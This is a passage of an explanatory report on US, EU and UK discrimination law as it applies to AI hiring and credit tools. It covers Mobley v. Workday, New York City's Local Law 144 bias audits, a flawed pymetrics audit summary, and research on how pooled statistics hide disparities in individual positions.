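The practical loss for audits of AI may be small at first. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that even before the executive order, the EEOC had brought no case of its own over an employer's use of AI. Private applicants were already bringing most of these cases, and they can still sue.

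### The new rule for lenders

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) made a more direct change to Regulation B, its rule on credit discrimination, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The regulation had recognised disparate impact since 1977 under the name "effects test", but the version in force since July 21, 2026 states that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies".

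The CFPB's main reason for the rule is that the Act's text does not mention effects. It also says that the Supreme Court has not read every anti-discrimination law to allow disparate-impact claims, as the law firm Winthrop & Weinstine notes. The CFPB received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell.

The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy organisation, is among the critics. Its *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* argues that Congress modelled the Act on Griggs and amended it several times without rejecting the effects test. Regulators under both parties accepted the test for almost 50 years. NCLC also cites Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows impact claims.

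The history supports the critics, but the text is less clear. Title VII covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" someone's status as an employee, and the Supreme Court relied on similar wording when it recognised disparate-impact claims under the age and housing discrimination laws. The credit law has no such phrase. Courts must now interpret it without deferring to the CFPB's view.

Plaintiffs in two lawsuits have asked federal courts to set the rule aside. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in Washington, DC. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on October 29, according to NCLC's announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

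Disparate treatment remains unlawful under the new rule. Using a neutral criterion as a stand-in for a protected trait is also unlawful, but only if someone designed or applied the criterion to intentionally advantage or disadvantage people because of that trait. For example, a credit model might learn from past data to give lower scores to applicants with certain surnames. A matched test could prove that it does so, but the lender could reply that nobody intended it. The lender would find it harder to defend a model that responds to an explicit statement of race.

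Lenders may still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under state lending laws, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. New York's financial regulator has told lenders that New York law may impose this liability, and NCLC reports that Maryland wrote discriminatory effects into its fair housing law in May 2026. In employment, both disparate treatment and disparate impact claims remain available under federal and state law, according to the law firm Littler.

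### Mobley v. Workday

In the most important US case about AI hiring software, the question of discrimination itself is still at an early stage. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. The judge rejected claims that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed claims of disparate impact, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

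The case matters to vendors because Workday did not employ or reject anyone itself. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court held that Workday was not an "employment agency", since nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But Workday could be its customers' "agent" if they had delegated to it their traditional task of advancing or rejecting applicants. The ruling lets the claim continue without establishing that customers delegated this task or that the software discriminated.

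In June 2026, the court also allowed claims under California's employment law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools there, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood. Workday has disputed the age claims by arguing that the federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no right to bring impact claims, and two federal appeals courts have agreed in other cases, according to the trade publication HR Dive. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not address age.

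Most of the current dispute is about whether applicants can sue together. The court provisionally approved a nationwide group for the age claims in May 2025, and more than 15,000 people have joined. In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger classes. On November 10, Workday opposed that request and asked the court to break up the age group (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). The hearing is on March 9, 2027.

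Workday's objections indicate what the plaintiffs' evidence would have to show. The company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the case. Each customer decides whether to turn the features on and how to configure them, and two different companies built them. Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation.

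Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that did not. But most applicants would report these outcomes from both kinds of employer even if the features considerably lowered some groups' chances, because few applications lead to offers. The plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and received more than 27 million offers, about 8 for every 100 applications. Settling whether the features had an effect would require comparing selection rates.

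A matched test of Workday's features could supply some of the missing evidence. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs argue could have signalled his race. An auditor could replace it with a comparable college and see whether the score changes. Karvonen and Marks found that the language models they tested favoured Morehouse graduates, but Workday's software may behave differently. Even a clear effect on Workday's scores would not show that a customer had used them to reject anyone, so the plaintiffs would still need records from individual employers.

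### Testers and fictitious applicants

US courts have long accepted evidence from testers, who pose as applicants to find out how a business treats them. In Havens Realty v. Coleman (1982), a company told a white tester about vacant apartments and told a Black tester there were none. The Supreme Court held that the Black tester could sue even though she never intended to rent, because the Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about available housing. The white tester, who had been told the truth, could not sue on that ground.

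Employment testers have had mixed results when they sue. In Fair Employment Council v. BMC Marketing (1994), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC did not let testers pursue their own claims over an employment agency's refusal to refer them. In Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services (2000), the federal appeals court in Chicago let two Black testers sue under Title VII. It rejected their claim under an older law against racial discrimination in contracts because they did not intend to take the job.

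A generated applicant has no rights under Havens, because no real person received the false information or lost the opportunity. The organisation running the audit may also be unable to sue. In FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine (2024), the Supreme Court called Havens an unusual case and held that an organisation cannot create a right to sue by spending money on research and advocacy. It is therefore safest to use generated cases as evidence in a claim by a real applicant or a regulator.

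Creating fictitious accounts raises a separate legal risk because many websites' terms of service prohibit them. In Sandvig v. Barr, researchers planned to post fictitious job seekers and jobs on hiring websites to test for discrimination. They feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In 2020, a federal district court held that merely breaking a public website's terms of service is not a crime under that law.

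The ruling helps auditors, but it does not bind other courts. The judge did not decide whether the Constitution protects this kind of research, because the narrower ruling made that unnecessary. A website can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract, and state computer laws may differ. The Supreme Court also read the hacking law narrowly in Van Buren v. United States (2021), but it left open whether a contract or policy alone can make access unauthorised. Auditors who test a model through an ordinary paid account do not have to invent users, but they still need to check the provider's terms.

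### Direct and indirect discrimination in EU and UK law

EU and UK law draw a similar distinction under different names. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably, because of a protected trait, than another person is or would be treated in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule or practice that puts a group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. The main texts are three EU directives, from 2000 and 2006, and the UK's Equality Act 2010.

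A matched pair is especially suited to testing for direct discrimination, because the legal test is how the employer *would* have treated someone else. Intent matters less in Britain than in the United States. In James v Eastleigh Borough Council (1990), a council let people swim free once they reached pensionable age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords held that it had discriminated against a man of 61, who would have swum free if he had been a woman. A court could apply this reasoning to software that lowers an applicant's score because of their sex.

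A name is not the same as an ethnic origin. In Jyske Finans (2017), a lender asked for extra identification from borrowers born outside the EU and a few neighbouring countries. The EU's Court of Justice held that country of birth alone did not establish a difference in treatment based on ethnic origin. Defendants could make a similar argument about names, and an auditor could answer it with results from many names and other cues.

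The distinction between direct and indirect discrimination matters because employers generally cannot justify direct discrimination, apart from narrow exceptions such as genuine job requirements. Age is different, since employers can justify even direct age discrimination. Accuracy is not a general defence. In Test-Achats (2011), the Court of Justice struck down a rule that let insurers charge men and women different prices on the basis of accurate statistics. Indirect discrimination is lawful if the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim, or in the UK's wording, a "proportionate means" of achieving one. This test is stricter than the Office of Legal Counsel's "reasonable" standard.

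Neither system has a four-fifths rule. In Seymour-Smith (1999), 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a British requirement of two years' service for protection against unfair dismissal, a ratio of 0.89. The Court of Justice said that this gap did not appear large enough, but that a smaller one might count if it persisted for a long time.

The biggest procedural difference between US law and EU and UK law is the burden of proof. Under McDonnell Douglas, a US employer only has to produce evidence of a legitimate reason. In the EU and the UK, once a claimant has proved facts from which a court could infer discrimination, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate. A repeatable gap between matched applications could be enough to shift the burden, and an employer that cannot explain its model would then struggle to meet it.

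EU law also makes it risky for employers to withhold information. In Danfoss (1989), women earned less on average under a pay system that employees could not understand, and the Court of Justice required the employer to prove that the system was fair. In Meister (2012), the court held that a rejected applicant has no right to see the successful candidate's file, but that a court may take an employer's refusal to disclose anything into account.

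Claimants must still establish the initial facts. In Royal Mail v Efobi (2021), a Black postman of Nigerian origin had applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 jobs at the company. The UK Supreme Court held that the burden of proof had not shifted to Royal Mail, because he had not proved enough about how the company had treated comparable candidates. A matched test could supply that kind of comparison when the decision-maker is software.

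Claimants alleging indirect discrimination do not have to explain why a practice has the effect it does. In Essop v Home Office (2017), the pass rate for Black and minority ethnic civil servants on a promotion test was 40.3% of the rate for white candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that their claims could proceed anyway. People disadvantaged by an opaque model could rely on the same principle, provided they have the selection rates.

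## Laws that require bias testing, and what a passed audit shows

Discrimination law mostly doesn't require employers and lenders to test their software, but a few newer laws require or reward testing. The best documented is New York City's Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain hiring software without a recent independent bias audit. But the law sets no passing score, and it lets auditors combine data on applicants for unrelated jobs. A tool can therefore have a reassuring published result and still reject one group far more often than another for particular jobs.

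### New York City's Local Law 144

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation about job applicants or employees up for promotion. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, it does so only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

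The law therefore doesn't cover an employer that gives a résumé score and a recruiter's rating equal weight. Employers decide for themselves whether they are covered, and the law firm Fisher Phillips notes that they can properly consider themselves exempt if human managers play the predominant role. The law also doesn't apply to software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the official guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

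An auditor is not independent if they helped build, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors. A vendor can commission the audit of its own tool, but the employer is responsible for making sure there is one.

Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary on its website, which includes:

- the date of the audit and the date the employer began using the tool;
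- the source of the data, with an explanation;
- the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate and the impact ratio for each group;
- the number of people whose sex or race is unknown.

Each audit is valid for one year. Employers must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

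### Ratios for selection and for scores

For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

For tools that only give scores, the rules replace the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The impact ratio is a group's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group. In one of the city's examples, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Three of the 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of the 16 Hispanic men, so the impact ratio for Asian women is 25%/75% = 0.33.

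An employer with this result could keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. According to the city's guidance, the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". Other laws against discrimination still apply, and the published ratio might prompt a claim under them.

The scoring rate can also miss large disparities. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that it can't reliably detect bias, because it ignores how scores are distributed above and below the median. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for a job, and 50 from each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, but if the 20 highest scorers are all from group A and the employer interviews only them, nobody from group B gets an interview.

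### Historical, pooled and test data

An audit normally has to use historical data, meaning records of real people the tool has assessed. These records can come from several employers, and under the guidance those employers need not have used the tool to fill the same type of position. An employer can rely on an audit of pooled records if the employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool before.

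Auditors can use test data only when there are too few historical records for a "statistically significant" audit, and the city leaves them to interpret that term. It sets no requirements for the data themselves, except that the summary must explain where they came from and why the auditor used them, so generated applicants could qualify as test data.

Matched résumés could also make the ratio misleading. The program described earlier, which rejects every résumé with an employment gap, would get a perfect 1.0 on them. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed 116 audits published under the law up to November 2024 and lists "problematic uses of 'test data'" among their main weaknesses.

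Missing demographic data is another weakness. Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the city bars auditors from inferring it, so the ratios leave these people out. Suppose 1,000 applicants in each of two groups state their race, and the tool selects 500 from group A and 450 from group B, a ratio of 0.90. Another 500 in each group don't state it, and the tool selects 250 of them from group A and 140 from group B. The selection rates for all applicants are then 50% and 39.3%, so the true ratio is 0.79. Gerchick and colleagues found that, once they allowed for missing data, tools' ratios could often fall below four-fifths.

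The rules also don't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole decision process around it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. The law doesn't require auditors to check for bias by age, disability or pregnancy either, an omission that Gerchick and Akselrod of the American Civil Liberties Union criticize. They also found published audits that named neither the tool nor its vendor.

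### Compliance and enforcement

Few employers have published bias audits or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that had open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes the same study.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have decided that theirs falls outside the definition. An outsider can't tell these cases from violations, which makes the law hard to enforce.

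New York State's comptroller examined the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The comptroller criticised how the city handled complaints and found errors in its compliance reviews. The city had found one potential violation among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city has since agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

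### What one passed audit covered

The hiring software company pymetrics, now owned by Harver, received a passing audit just before enforcement began. Applicants play online games, and a separate model for each job scores them on how they play. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) bases its overall "PASS" on people who applied during 2022. The impact ratio was 0.915 for Black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants. The lowest ratio for any combination of race and sex was 0.871, for Asian women.

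Pymetrics staff, not BABL AI, ran the tests that produced these figures. BABL AI's auditors inspected documents and data samples, observed some of the analysis and interviewed employees. Under their criteria, pymetrics could still have passed with a ratio below 0.8 if it had justified the result. The pass therefore means that the company had tested and documented its software as the criteria required. BABL AI states that it did not certify the model as "bias-free".

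Harver describes the result more generously in its *Summary of Bias Audit Results*, which presents a BABL AI audit of the same platform. Harver says the findings indicate compliance, "ensuring that our tools are fair and unbiased".

The 2023 figures are also inconsistent. The table for sex lists 197,821 men, but the table that combines sex with race lists 237,416. Swapped labels for men and women in one of the tables would explain the difference, and that table would then show the wrong sex as having the higher selection rate.

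The rates for race have a different problem. White men passed 57.4% of the time and white women 59.8%, yet the figure for all white applicants is 55.4%. All three figures could be right only if almost none of the roughly 8,300 white applicants who didn't state their sex had passed. More likely, the calculation counted these people as applicants but left them out when counting who passed. The same pattern appears for Black, Asian and Hispanic applicants, so the error probably has little effect on the ratios between races. But the software passed the audit with these tables in the published summary.

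### How pooling hides a disparity

Even without errors, pooled figures can hide large disparities in particular jobs. Suppose an employer uses one vendor's software for two jobs, and each job has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B.

| | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
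| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

In each job, the disadvantaged group's ratio is 40%/60% = 0.67, well below four-fifths. Group B is disadvantaged in the first job and group A in the second, so the disparities cancel out when the auditor combines the two jobs. Someone from group B who applied only for the first job still faces the disparity there. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs.

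Pooling results across jobs can hide a disparity in one job even when no other job has a disparity in the opposite direction. Suppose there are ten jobs of equal size. In nine, the selection rate is 50% for both groups. In the tenth, it is 50% for group A and 20% for group B, so the ratio of B's rate to A's is 0.40. The pooled rates are 50% and 47%, a ratio of 0.94.

Separate figures for each job are imprecise when a job has few applicants. With 100 applicants from each group, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in job 1 about 0.5% of the time. With 30 from each group and the same selection rates, it would do so about 12% of the time.

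### Four million applications, examined by position

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows how much pooling can hide in practice. The study uses pymetrics' records of 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics supplied the data under an agreement that gave the company no power to edit or block the research.

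For each position, pymetrics trained a model on game results to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role from random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and the standard cutoff for a recommendation was 0.5. The models' inputs never included names or stated race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before use.

In the pooled results, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio, between the Black and white rates, was 0.90, which looked acceptable. An earlier study by pymetrics researchers had also pooled the data and found nothing that would prompt legal scrutiny.

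Bommasani and colleagues then analysed each position separately. They counted a position as having an adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after false-discovery correction. They excluded groups with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data | 772 | 883 |
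| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had treated the group like the most-selected one | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Positions with adverse impact received more applications than average, so 10.6% of positions accounted for a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Without the correction for multiple tests, 17.6% of positions would have shown adverse impact against Black applicants and 8.5% against Asian applicants.

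Grouping positions by occupation hid almost all of this. Only one occupational group studied, architecture and engineering, had an average ratio below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. Those figures come from ten positions or fewer.

The results are consistent with BABL AI's audit, which covered part of the same period and found a pooled ratio of 0.915 for Black applicants, compared with 0.90. That audit followed the city's rules, which allow such pooling. Bommasani and colleagues argue that auditors should instead report each position separately, because US guidelines on adverse impact apply to individual jobs.

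The researchers' findings don't prove unlawful discrimination. They had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, and couldn't tell whether a fairer model would have worked as well. They also didn't know how employers used the recommendations, although they think applicants without one were very likely to be rejected. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, so the researchers expect their totals to be too low. The ratios could be too high or too low if applicants who stated their race differed from those who didn't.

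Harver did not respond to a request for comment on the study, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

### Rejection by every employer

When many employers use one vendor, the same people may fail everywhere. The study also looked for this problem, which impact ratios can't reveal even when calculated separately for each position. Applicants could replay pymetrics' games only after 330 days, so every application within that time used the same results. In 42 cases, positions at different companies shared a model, so an applicant would get the same score at each.

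Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them. Bommasani and colleagues compared the share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied with the share they would expect if each position kept its usual rejection rate but decisions were independent across positions. The actual share was higher no matter how many positions people applied to. But in Kline and colleagues' data from the large résumé experiment, rejections were about as concentrated as independent decisions would produce.

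The researchers suggest that the difference may come from relying on a single vendor. However, Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants vary, and ten unrelated employers may all reject a weak one. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the vendor's effect from that of applicants' abilities.

In a simulation, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 past applicants through 495 models. Every applicant received recommendations from at least 52. When the researchers limited each person to models for positions they might plausibly have applied to, applicants needed 25 applications to bring their chance of total rejection below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

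### Testing under state law

Other US states have generally not required an audit like New York City's. California comes closest to rewarding employers that do one. Under employment regulations in force since October 2025, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim over an automated decision system, as are the testing's quality, recency, scope and results, and what the employer did about them. An audit may therefore help an employer less in court if it found a disparity and the employer changed nothing. Employers must also keep records of these systems' decisions for four years.

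California's regulators have since stressed that existing discrimination law applies fully to automated decisions, and legislators are considering further testing requirements, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and from using zip codes as a stand-in for one. Employers must also tell workers and applicants when they use AI in employment decisions. The law doesn't require testing, but an employer that never tests will have trouble knowing whether it complies. A separate Illinois law applies to employers that rely only on AI analysis of video interviews to decide whom to meet in person. They must report the race and ethnicity of the people who do and don't advance, and the state checks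 the reports for signs of racial bias.

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required many employers and lenders to assess their high-risk systems every year for the risk of discrimination. In May 2026, before that law took effect, the legislature replaced it with one that relies mainly on notices, explanations of unfavourable decisions and human review. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027 and has no general requirement to test for bias.

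### The EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the main duty to look for bias falls on providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or sell them under their own name. They must check their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

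These duties have not yet started. They were due to begin applying on August 2, 2026, but an amendment postponed them, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates depend on the type of system:

- **December 2, 2027** for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring and managing workers, assessing people's creditworthiness, and triaging emergency patients.
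- **August 2, 2028** for AI in products that already need a safety assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices.

The Act sets no numerical threshold for fairness. Providers must define metrics and thresholds that suit the system's purpose before testing against them. They must also document how they measured potentially discriminatory effects. A provider could choose an impact ratio of 0.8, a maximum flip rate or something else, and would have to defend that choice to regulators.

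To find out whether a system disadvantages an ethnic group, a provider may need to know people's ethnicity, which EU privacy law treats as especially sensitive. The same protection covers religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The Act as adopted in 2024 lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary, on six conditions:

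1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
2. The provider limits reuse of the data and protects it with strong security measures, such as replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
5. The provider deletes the data after correcting the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever comes first.
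6. The provider records why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do.

The first condition makes generated cases legally relevant. A provider can use invented applicants to test whether its model responds to names, so it probably has no grounds for collecting real people's ethnicity if that is all it wants to know. The case for using real data is much stronger if the provider wants to know whether the model rejects more applicants from one ethnic group, because invented applicants can't be used to measure that. The fourth condition could make it difficult for an independent auditor to check the result.

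### What generated cases add to a required audit

Generated cases can fill several gaps in an audit like New York City's. With them, an auditor can test a tool before anyone applies, and can send thousands of cases to a model for a job that attracts only 30 applicants. The auditor decides which group each case represents, so no demographic data is missing. The cases can also cover traits that the city doesn't require auditors to check, such as age and disability. If the ratio for real applicants is low, matched sets can help show whether names or other demographic cues contribute to it.

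Automated audits can also cover uses that no audit law mentions. Alexander and colleagues note that prominent audits and regulations focus on high-stakes decisions such as hiring, but that stereotyping in everyday interactions can do harm too.

Generated cases still can't replace the selection rates of real applicants. The pymetrics models are an extreme example because an applicant's game results contain no name for an auditor to change. An auditor could invent game results for each group, but would first have to assume how the groups' results differ, which is part of what the audit is meant to measure.

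Rerunning real data is more useful for such a tool. The simulation by Bommasani and colleagues ran the same past applicants' data through hundreds of models. With enough people from each group, an auditor could use this method to compare selection rates for every model, including those for jobs with few applicants. The rates would describe the shared pool rather than the people who applied for each job, so the auditor would still have to report the actual results for each position with enough applicants.
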